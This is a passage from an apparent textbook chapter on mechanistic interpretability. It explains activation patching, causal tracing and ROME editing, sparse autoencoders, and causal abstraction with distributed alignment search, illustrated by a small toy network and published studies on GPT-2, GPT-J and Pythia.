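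The contrast input determines which effect we measure. Replacing "key" with "keys" changes little except grammatical number. Replacing it with "dogs" also changes the meaning, and adding random noise to the vector for "key" may destroy all the information it carries about the word. An activation can mediate the effect of one of these changes and not another.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. The three steps above corrupt a clean run with an activation from the contrast run. Many experiments instead restore a clean activation in a run on a corrupted input. If a model needs two components together, as Pearl's patient needs both drug and aspirin, corrupting either one ruins the answer, but restoring just one doesn't repair it. If either component is enough by itself, corrupting just one doesn't change the answer, but restoring one repairs it. It is therefore safer to run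 the experiment in both directions.

The output measure is usually a probability or a logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two words. Probabilities are easy to understand, but the same change in the logit difference can change them by different amounts. If "is" and "are" are the only options, raising the logit difference by 2 takes the probability of "is" from 0.50 to 0.88 when the difference starts at 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.99 when it starts at 3. Measured as a logit difference, the effect is 2 in both cases. But this measure ignores all other words, so it won't register a patch that makes the model write "was" instead of either.

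### An average of zero

Average effects can be misleading even in a network whose workings we know completely. For each of the small network's eight inputs whose first pair matches, we can patch in the first two units of layer 1 from an input whose first pair differs. This changes a from 0 to 1.

| Original input | b | Answer before | Answer after | Indirect effect on "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
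| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | same | different | −1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | different | same | +1 |

Each of the other six inputs behaves like one of these two, and b is 0 on four of the eight. The average indirect effect is therefore zero, although the patch changed the answer every time.

Another measure can give a very different average for the same patches. The share of correct answers falls from 100% to 0%. The sum before the last ReLU rises by 0.01 when b = 0 and falls by 1.99 when b = 1, an average change of −0.99. This average correctly suggests that the first pair matters, but it is so large only because the sum falls far below zero, and how far below zero it falls doesn't affect the answer.

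Something similar could happen in a language model that represents negation. Adding "not" makes "good" negative and "bad" less negative, so a component that carries this information could have almost no average effect on the output's sentiment. An average effect near zero is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused, especially if its effect plausibly depends on the rest of the input.

Researchers can guard against this by reporting effects separately for different contexts, here b = 0 and b = 1, or by measuring the effect on the correct answer. They can also average the absolute values of the effects. But absolute values never cancel, so even an irrelevant component will get a positive score if the measurements fluctuate. These scores therefore need a baseline, such as the effect of patching randomly chosen components.

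### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought Pearl's definitions to language models. They studied GPT-2, which tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". Their measure was the ratio of the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype to the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change:

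13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

They repeated this for 169 professions in 17 sentence templates. The average total effect in the small version of GPT-2 was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. The average was about 129 for professions that people associate with women and 15 for those they associate with men.

Vig and colleagues measured indirect effects by keeping "nurse" in the sentence and giving chosen neurons at that word the values they take for "man". Patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and most of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer. But the effects of patching the neurons one at a time summed to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 for patching them all together. Vig and colleagues call this synergy.

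Their measure probably accounts for part of that gap. Changing "nurse" to "man" multiplies the ratio by about 94. If two components each multiplied it by 9.7, each would have an effect of about 8.7 by itself (the multiplier minus one). Those effects add up to about 17.4, but together the components would produce the full effect of roughly 93. On a logarithmic scale, each would contribute half the effect, with no synergy. Vig and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with three other measures and found similar overall patterns, though the effects were less concentrated.

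They also studied attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each separately determine which earlier words to draw information from. They used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). The contrast input replaced "she" with "he". Patching just 10 of the small model's 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect.

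The heads interacted much less than the neurons. The sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Vig and colleagues also measured each head's indirect effect from both the original input and the changed input. The two measurements would be equal without interaction. A line fitted through these pairs had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation. So the direct and indirect effects approximately added up to the total effect, which isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network.

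One reason for caution is that the analysis excluded sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. For the small model, this left 87 of 160 sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. Filtering makes sense for studying how a bias works when it occurs, but it removes the cases in which effects might have canceled each other out.

The contrast input also affected the results. Replacing professions with "person" and measuring the probability of "they" produced effects that were spread much more evenly across the layers. The original contrast is imperfect because "man" differs from "nurse" in more than gender.

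### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where a model retrieves a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, the largest version with 1.5 billion parameters, will predict "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, restores activations instead of corrupting them:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save all its activations.
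2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, at one word and one layer, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states near the end of the network, at the last word of the prompt, also had strong effects. This was expected because the model makes its prediction there, but the effect at the subject's name was a new finding.

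Indirect effects aren't shares of a total, so a figure of 47% for layer 15 doesn't mean that the other 53% passes through other parts of the model. When the second pair of the small network matches, a change in x₂ passes entirely through layer 1 and then entirely through layer 2, so each layer mediates 100% of the effect. The layers of a transformer also follow one another, so their separate effects can't be added up either.

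Meng and colleagues then restored the contributions of MLP and attention layers separately. At the last token of the subject, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention only 1.6. To test whether the MLP layers performed computation of their own or only passed on a signal from lower layers, they restored a state but froze the later MLP layers at that token to their values in the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, so those layers had been acting through the MLP layers above them. Under Pearl's definitions, this is a path-specific effect, meaning an effect through some paths while the others are blocked.

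"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the last word. This seems reasonable, but the noise destroys nearly everything about the subject, so a restored activation might help by conveying that the subject is a building in America, rather than that it is in Seattle. Swapping in the name of a landmark in another city would better test whether the activation conveys the city, and it would avoid word vectors that no real text produces.

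### Tracing and editing

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by editing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value v when multiplied by a key k. The key k* stands for the subject. The value v* is a vector that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME then changes the matrix to

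Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The edit uses C, which records which keys are common in ordinary text, to disturb other memories as little as possible. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*.

In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this figure alone is little evidence of where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues put more weight on a harder test with false statements, where they report that ROME's edits also worked on paraphrases without affecting other subjects, while rival methods failed at one or the other. But ROME finds v* by searching for a vector that produces the new answer, so a successful edit shows that the layer can insert a fact, while the original may still have come from somewhere else.

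If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction fact by fact. For each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it measured both the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at nine of the model's layers. Success was measured as the increase in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

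At layer 6, the one ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing often located facts in layers that ROME does not edit, such as layers 16 to 20, yet editing those facts at layer 6 worked well.

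One weakness of this test is that almost every edit succeeded. The average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from failures there, leaving little variation at other layers for tracing results to predict. However, Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion with other measures of success, editing methods and models.

They then changed the editing problem to resemble tracing more closely. In "Fact Forcing", the edit has to make the model give the true answer when the subject is noisy. Tracing now helped predict editing success, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

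The small network shows why editing a unit can change the answer even when tracing gives that unit a score of zero. The effect of x₂ on the answer passes entirely through h₁ and h₂, so a trace of that effect gives h₃ a score of zero. But we can make the network answer "different" on the input 1, 1, 0, 0 by adding 1 inside the ReLU of h₃, which makes b equal to 1. This edit works because the later layers combine both pairs.

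Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to study how models store facts, but their results refute the idea that it tells us which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. If so, an edit should work equally well at any layer in this range, whichever one tracing picks out. That explains some of the results, but not why edits also worked outside the range, at layers 1 and 25 of 28.

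Researchers have continued to use tracing for editing. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied it to a toy two-layer transformer and edited the first MLP layer because it had the higher tracing score. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and measured editing success at each layer for three kinds of weight matrix, which is a more direct way to choose where to edit. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which edits guided by tracing rivaled fine-tuning. This suggests that tracing may help in practice, but to answer Hase and colleagues, the edits would have to beat the same edits made at a fixed, well-chosen layer.

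### Choosing the mediator

So far the mediators have been neurons, attention heads and whole layers. These are convenient because the network's design already separates them, but that doesn't give us reason to expect each one to carry a single meaningful variable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of mediator as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

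The small network shows how patching single neurons can mislead. Suppose the original input is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the contrast is 0, 1, 1, 1. In both, the first pair's values differ and the second pair's match, so the answer is "different". Patching h₁ alone sets both h₁ and h₂ to 0, and the answer becomes "same". Patching h₂ alone sets both to 1, which no real input does, and the answer remains "different". Patching their sum changes nothing, which is correct because the later layers use only whether the first pair's values differ, and they differ in both inputs. Someone who tested only single neurons would find that h₁ mediates an effect, even though the contrast didn't change anything about the first pair that the later layers use.

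Directions and subspaces (sets of directions) avoid this problem if we can find the right ones. Geiger and colleagues found the relations in a trained network only after rotating the hidden layer, so patching individual units would have missed them. But there are infinitely many directions, and a search for one that changes the output may find a direction that works only because the search selected for it, so we should check the result on new inputs.

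Sparse autoencoders offer a ready-made list of candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with most of the f's equal to zero

The directions d₁ to dₙ stay fixed, and the f's, called features, change with the input. Many features seem to correspond to recognizable topics, and they are often easier to interpret than neurons.

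However, there may be several equally good dictionaries for the same activations. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who showed that sparse features aren't a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that when autoencoders were trained separately on the same kind of data, individual features could be unstable, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. If so, a claim about a subspace is safer than a claim about a single feature.

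We can see the problem in the first two units of layer 1. One exact decomposition uses h₁ and h₂ themselves as features:

(h₁, h₂) = h₁(1, 0) + h₂(0, 1)

Another uses their sum and difference:

(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ + h₂)(½, ½) + (h₁ − h₂)(½, −½)

Averaged over the four possible values of the first pair, the first decomposition has half a feature active and the second has one, so choosing the sparser one would mean choosing h₁ and h₂. But layer 2 uses only their sum, which is a single feature in the second decomposition and is split between two in the first. Suppose the second pair matches, and we patch a feature from an input whose first pair doesn't match into one whose first pair does. Patching the sum always flips the answer, while patching h₁ alone flips it only half the time.

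Researchers may identify the right mediator and still not know what it does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the output, from its causal role, the operation it performs. To identify the role, researchers need to predict how the output will change under many different patches. Patching can test a whole proposed algorithm in the same way.

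### Joint effects, speech and images

Patching one component at a time can miss components that matter only in combination. Yan and colleagues patched pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small, and compared each joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects. Some joint effects were larger than the sum and others were smaller. This is compatible with the near-additivity that Vig and colleagues found across all heads, because deviations in opposite directions can cancel in a total.

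Testing every combination is impractical. There are more than 700 trillion ways to choose 10 heads out of 144. Yan and colleagues therefore let each component be partly patched during the search:

patched output = (1 − m) × own output + m × output from the contrast run

Here m can be anything from 0 to 1 for each component. The search adjusts all the m's at once to maximize the joint effect, while a penalty pushes most of them to 0 and the rest to 1. On a medium-sized GPT-2 and a set of sentences about gender bias, the search was 229 times as fast as adding the best component at each step, and the set it found was nearly as good. It was 1.76 times as fast as picking the components with the largest separate effects, and it found a better set. The search can show that a small set of components has a large joint effect for a given contrast and measure. But another set might have just as large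 an effect, and we can't tell from the size of the effect what the components do.

In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) repeated Meng and colleagues' experiment on SpiritLM, a text model with further training on speech. They turned written prompts into synthetic speech and kept the facts that the model could recall. For text prompts, the indirect effects looked almost the same as in the original text model, with a strong effect around the subject's name. For speech prompts, they were much weaker and more diffuse, though still visible around the subject's name.

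This could mean that the model only partly reuses its way of recalling facts when it hears a question. Modica and colleagues say they can't rule out other causes, such as noise or errors in matching speech tokens to words. A speech recognition program got 19% of the words in the synthetic prompts wrong, partly because names are hard to transcribe. A spoken word also takes up several tokens, so restoring one of them may recover less of the word than restoring a text token does. The indirect effect also depends on how much the added noise lowered the answer's probability, which may differ between text and speech. The results are good evidence that the text mechanism survived the extra training, but only suggestive evidence about how the model handles speech.

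*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) compares two tasks in models that answer questions about images: naming the objects in a picture and giving the coordinates of a box around one of them. A very small number of attention heads mediated the effect in each task, and the most important heads were largely different for the two. These heads were in the early and middle layers of the LLaVA models and in the middle and later layers of InternVL. Locating an object also depended on heads that were critical for naming it, which suggests that the models first identify an object and then locate it. The layers don't generalize from one model family to another, but the concentration of the effect in a few heads might, since Vig and colleagues also found it in GPT-2.

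## Testing which algorithm the representations carry out

Patching can show that a state affects the output without showing what it contributes. In the small network with four inputs, reversing the record of whether x₁ and x₂ match reverses the answer every time. If the network also used a record of whether x₁ and x₃ match, reversing that record could have the same effect. So finding a state whose reversal always flips the answer doesn't show which comparison the state records. Causal abstraction addresses this problem by testing the predictions of a whole algorithm.

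### Two algorithms with the same answers

The pairs algorithm follows the wording of the task. It sets P to 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, sets Q to 1 if x₃ and x₄ differ, and answers "different" if P and Q are unequal. The cross algorithm instead sets R to 1 if x₁ and x₃ differ, sets S to 1 if x₂ and x₄ differ, and answers "different" if R and S are unequal.

When every input is 0 or 1, the two algorithms give the same answer for all sixteen combinations of inputs, because both amount to checking whether an odd number of inputs are 1. We therefore can't tell from the network's answers which algorithm it uses.

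A patch can distinguish the pairs algorithm from the cross algorithm. We use 0, 0, 0, 0 as the original input and 0, 0, 1, 1 as the contrast. P is 0 for both, so copying P from the contrast leaves the pairs algorithm's answer at "same". R is 0 for the original and 1 for the contrast, so copying R changes the cross algorithm's answer to "different". In the network, h₁ and h₂ are 0 for both inputs, so copying them doesn't change the network's answer. We would expect this if they hold P, but not if they hold R.

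A single patch is rarely enough to show which algorithm a network uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by computing x + y first and then adding z. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. If some state holds x + y, copying that state from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into the original run should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But if the state held y + z, the output would also be 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Copying the state from a run on 4, 5 and 7 instead can distinguish the two hypotheses, because the output should be 12 if the state holds x + y and 13 if it holds y + z.

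### When an algorithm describes a network

Causal abstraction is the relation in which a simpler algorithm predicts the effects of interventions on a network. It requires an alignment map, which says which parts or directions of an activation correspond to which variable of the algorithm. The map gives us two translations. One, τ, turns the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns an edit to the network into an edit to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues state the condition as

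τ(result of running the network with edit i) = result of running the algorithm with edit ω(i)

for every edit i that we allow. Editing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the edit and then running the algorithm. The algorithm can leave out details of the network, but it must be right about the effects of every allowed edit.

Researchers usually patch in values from other inputs and compare only the final outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these experiments in which the network produces the output the algorithm predicts.

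For the pairs algorithm, we can align P with h₁ and h₂, and Q with h₃ and h₄. P is 1 when h₁ + h₂ is 1, and Q is 1 when h₃ + h₄ is 1. Layer 2 has no counterpart in the algorithm. Each experiment uses one original input, one contrast that supplies P and another that supplies Q, giving 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations. The network outputs "different" exactly when the two patched sums are unequal, so its interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%.

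Layer 1 can't hold the cross algorithm's variables, R and S. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both produce the activation 0, 0, 0, 0, but R and S are both 0 for one input and both 1 for the other, so no function of the activation can compute either variable correctly for both inputs.

We can also calculate the highest score that the cross algorithm could get at this layer. Suppose we patch R from each of the sixteen inputs into each of the sixteen, which makes 256 experiments. The algorithm's prediction depends on R in the contrast and S in the original. Layer 1 reveals these values only for inputs in which both pairs differ, a quarter of the total. So the two activations determine the prediction in 1/16 of the experiments. In the rest, the prediction is "different" exactly half the time for any given pair of activations. The best possible accuracy is

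1/16 + ½ × 15/16 = 17/32

or 136 of the 256 experiments, about 53%. This limit holds for every alignment map, however complicated.

The result also depends on which layer we patch. At the inputs, patching x₁ and x₃ together passes every test for R, and patching x₁ and x₂ together passes every test for P. Both algorithms fit there because the network hasn't compared any inputs yet. A perfect score shows that we can set a variable at some location, but the network may not compute it until a later layer.

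Geiger and colleagues' first large test used pairs of sentences with several quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The network had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The candidate algorithms compare matching phrases in the two sentences and combine the results step by step. A BERT model trained further on the task got 88.5% of the test pairs right, and the results of the patching experiments matched parts of the algorithm. A recurrent network got 46.3% right and showed no such structure. This fits the idea that BERT succeeded because it had learned something like the algorithm, but two networks are too few to establish that.

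### Learning the alignment

Individual units in a trained network rarely correspond to an algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024) introduced distributed alignment search, which instead looks for directions in activation space that correspond to those variables.

1. Choose a layer and decide how many directions each variable gets.
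2. Run the network on an original input and a contrast input, and record their activations h and s.
3. Move h to the position of s along the directions v₁ to vₖ assigned to one variable, leaving everything perpendicular to them unchanged:

   h′ = h + [(s − h) · v₁]v₁ + … + [(s − h) · vₖ]vₖ

4. Let the later layers compute an output from h′, and compare it with the algorithm's answer after the corresponding edit.
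5. Adjust the directions to make the algorithm's answer more probable, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

The directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the search in effect rotates the activation space and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Researchers train the directions on many pairs of inputs, then measure the interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs. The search learns from the answers the algorithm gives after each edit, so it needs no probe.

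In the small network, the single direction v₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 is enough for P. Suppose the original input is 1, 0, 1, 1, with activation (1, 0, 0, 0), and the contrast input is 1, 1, 0, 0, with activation (0, 0, 0, 0). The formula gives h′ = (½, −½, 0, 0). The sum h₁ + h₂ is now 0, and the answer changes from "different" to "same", as the pairs algorithm predicts.

The 2024 study tested the method on a harder version of the same task, often called hierarchical equality. Each of the four inputs is an object represented by several numbers, and two objects match only if all their numbers are equal. Humans and chimpanzees can learn tasks of this form, but pigeons have not succeeded at them. Ordinary neural networks learned this one, although some psychologists had argued that such tasks require a system that manipulates symbols. Geiger and colleagues used this search to get the rotation they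 needed to find the two relations in a trained network.

In a replication, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, trained networks with three hidden layers to more than 99% accuracy on the task. With rotations, the pairs algorithm fitted substantially worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, plausibly because the network has largely combined the two relations by then. They also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer from the copy and the other three objects in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50%, which is about chance.

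### What the vehicle and the content become

If a rotation is needed, the vehicle of P is a direction, or the set of activations that lie in a certain region along it, rather than a unit or group of units. Geiger and colleagues credit Nicholas Shea with a similar 2007 suggestion that the vehicles in a neural network could be sets of points in its space of possible activations.

Researchers often use the word "feature" for two different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can mean a direction inside the model (the vehicle) or a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge (the content). An alignment map keeps the two apart because it links a direction in the network to a variable in the algorithm, and the variable has the content.

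The variable Q gets its content from its role in the algorithm. Suppose we know that x₃ and x₄ stand for two faces, and that the output indicates whether two relations are the same. In the pairs algorithm, Q takes one value when the faces match and another when they differ, and it affects the answer accordingly. So Q represents whether the faces match, and the part of the network aligned with Q has the same content. That part also meets Harding's three criteria, since we can even make it misrepresent the faces by setting it to the wrong value.

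This account takes the content of the inputs and outputs as given. It also makes the content of internal states depend on the alignment map, so if we allow too many maps, we will assign too many contents.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit that has two intermediate units. One unit records whether x₁ and x₂ match. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer, so the output doesn't depend on the first unit. No unit stores whether x₃ and x₄ match, but we can work this out from the two units together. The second pair matches if the first pair matches and the answer is "same", or if the first pair doesn't match and the answer isn't "same".

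If the alignment map can use this calculation, the circuit satisfies the condition for carrying out the pairs algorithm. To set P to "match", we would have to set the first unit to "match" and also replace the other unit's function with one that checks only whether x₃ and x₄ match. P then no longer corresponds to a set of activations, and its vehicle is at best an intervention on the circuit. Many people would say this circuit doesn't really carry out the pairs algorithm, but the formal condition doesn't exclude it.

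### A map from any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result. If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No layer merges inputs, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
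- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit in a suitable layer, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers.

The proof covers patches whose values come from real inputs or from earlier patches of the same kind. The alignment map can be any invertible function that recodes each activation with the same number of coordinates. Real inputs produce only countably many activations, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so we can choose a map under which each coordinate alone identifies the whole activation. Since no layer gives two inputs the same activation, we can read any variable of the algorithm from whichever coordinate we assign to it.

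A patch combines coordinates from different inputs, often producing a code that no single input would. We are free to choose which activation each new code stands for, so we pick one that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them to avoid using any twice. The alignment map then works rather like a look-up table for the effects of patches.

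The small network escapes the theorem because its first layer merges inputs. The sixteen inputs produce only nine different activations there, which is why the cross algorithm can't score above 53%. But it takes very little to remove this protection. The unit h₅, introduced earlier, copies x₁ and has no outgoing connections. Let's add h₅ and another idle unit, h₆, which copies x₃. We can now recover all four inputs from layer 1:

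x₁ = h₅, x₂ = h₅ − h₁ + h₂, x₃ = h₆, x₄ = h₆ − h₃ + h₄

An alignment map can use these formulas to recover the inputs, compute R and S from them, and represent each activation by the code (R, S, x₃, x₄, 0, 0). To turn a patched code back into an activation, the map finds the input with those values and returns the activation it produces. For example, if the original input is 0, 0, 0, 0 and R comes from 0, 0, 1, 1, the patched code is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). This corresponds to the input 1, 0, 0, 0, for which the network outputs "different", as the cross algorithm predicts. The network's output matches the algorithm's prediction in all 256 experiments.

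So two units that never affect an answer raise the cross algorithm's best possible score from 53% to 100%. The alignment map, not the network, compares x₁ with x₃ and then supplies an activation that leads the network to the required answer.

Language models probably produce different activations for different inputs, as the theorem requires. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly does so at every layer, if we ignore rounding. The proof covers the activations of all tokens together, and they conjecture that the last token's activation is enough to distinguish inputs. For trained models, they cite work from 2023 that recovered much of a text from its embedding. This is unsurprising, because the residual stream accumulates information.

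### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test what is possible in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest assigned individual units to variables, the next allowed rotations, and the most powerful were reversible neural networks, which can run backward as well as forward.

On the hierarchical-equality task, the powerful maps fitted the pairs algorithm almost perfectly at every layer, so the difference between the layers disappeared. The most complex map still reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. As training went on, simpler maps also began to score well.

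They also used a task called indirect object identification, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The example is ABBA because the order is Juana, Kristi, Kristi, and then the missing name, Juana.

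The models came from the Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet the powerful maps perfectly aligned all the models with the algorithm when their weights were still random. After training, the fit was worse for the two smaller models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations may have collapsed into a few directions late in training, which would make the information harder for the map to extract.

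For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to perform the task only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations scored close to perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores broadly followed the model's performance.

A model that can't perform a task does not carry out an algorithm for it. If the search still matches the model to such an algorithm, the alignment map must have supplied whatever the model lacked. The search trains the map on the algorithm's answers, so a powerful map can learn which activations make the model write each name.

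Powerful maps also failed to fit the algorithm that copies the first object, even though other tests suggested that the trained network's activations identify that object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. So in practice, a high score still depends on both the network and the map, but we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

### The old triviality arguments

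Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that if carrying out a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states, then almost everything carries out almost every computation. For example, a rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms in the sun, and we can label the first as the first state of a word processor, the second as the next state, and so on.

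A common reply is that the rock's states aren't causally related in the right way. David Chalmers proposed in 1996 that a system carrying out a computation must have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the computation, and that changes to the system's parts must have corresponding effects. The rock fails this test because nothing about it corresponds to what the word processor would have done if someone had pressed a different key.

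Causal abstraction makes this kind of requirement precise, but the theorem shows that even the precise version is too weak if any alignment map is allowed. Unlike Putnam's and Searle's arguments, the theorem applies only to networks that already give the right answers. However, it is more worrying for interpretability because it concerns a test that researchers use.

Geiger and colleagues read the proof more positively. It shows how to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, and on an interventionist view of explanation, a good explanation provides this kind of control. They therefore think causal abstraction with unrestricted maps may be enough for a single well-defined task.

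This seems too generous. With the two idle units, the alignment map gives us full control over the network's answers through R and S, but only because the map itself compares x₁ with x₃. Someone who used it to explain the answer to 0, 0, 1, 1 would say that the network detected two mismatches, between x₁ and x₃ and between x₂ and x₄, when it actually detected that both of its pairs match. Control is good evidence for an explanation only if the means of control doesn't perform the computation we are trying to find.

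### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation can't compare x₁ with x₃, so it is much less able to perform the computation being attributed to the network. The restriction also fits the common view that a later layer can easily use information in linear form. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although some variables take up several dimensions.

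But this remedy assumes that the representations are linear, which is one of the things we wanted to test. Researchers who only look for linear representations can't discover that a network uses other kinds. The evidence on linearity is mixed. Canby and colleagues found that nonlinear edits were more reliable than linear ones in BERT's early and middle layers, but less reliable in its last few. Sutter and colleagues found that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotations had learned part of the task themselves. The next section describes other ways linear subspaces can mislead.

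Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers tried control tasks and description length for this purpose in the debate over probes, and a 2024 study adapted control tasks to causal abstraction. An untrained copy of the network provides another control. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map scored about the same before and after training, so its score provides almost no information about what the model learned. The rotation's score rose a great deal with training, so it is more informative.

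We lack a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. If a rotation matches an algorithm 85% of the time and a small nonlinear map matches it 99% of the time, we have no agreed rule for deciding whether the improvement came from the network or the map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They are inclined to favor linear representations in their language-model experiment because the rotation's score followed the model's performance, but they admit they can't justify this formally.

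The most convincing test is whether the explanation still works on new kinds of input. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can say whether two shapes stand in the same relation as two faces. If she uses the pairs algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the state we found represents at best the sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

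The small network shows how much this test can add. Until now, every input has been 0 or 1. Suppose we also allow 2, and try 0, 1, 0, 2. Both pairs differ, so the pairs algorithm answers "same". The cross algorithm finds that x₁ and x₃ match but x₂ and x₄ don't, so it answers "different". In the network, a is 1 and b is 2, and the sum before the last ReLU is

|1 − 2| − 0.99 × (1 + 2) = −1.97

so the network answers "same". One new input rules out the cross algorithm without any patching, however well an alignment map fitted it before. Williams and colleagues argue for this use of behavior. They recommend looking for unusual cases and patterns of failure that are characteristic of a particular algorithm, instead of only measuring how often a model succeeds.

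The pairs algorithm still predicts the network's answers for all inputs made up of whole numbers from 0 to 199. It fails for the input 0, 1, 0, 200, where the sum is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01 and the network wrongly answers "different". The network therefore carries out the pairs algorithm only within a limited range, and we could not have learned this from the original sixteen inputs.

There is some evidence that this works for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, who located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task. For instance, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two others might be given prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The variables helped in cases where other prediction methods could fail.

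The powerful maps did much worse on inputs unlike their training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low. But they found that maps often did well on new examples that resembled the training data, even for networks with random weights. Held-out examples therefore need to differ from the training data in ways that should not matter to the algorithm, such as the choice of names.

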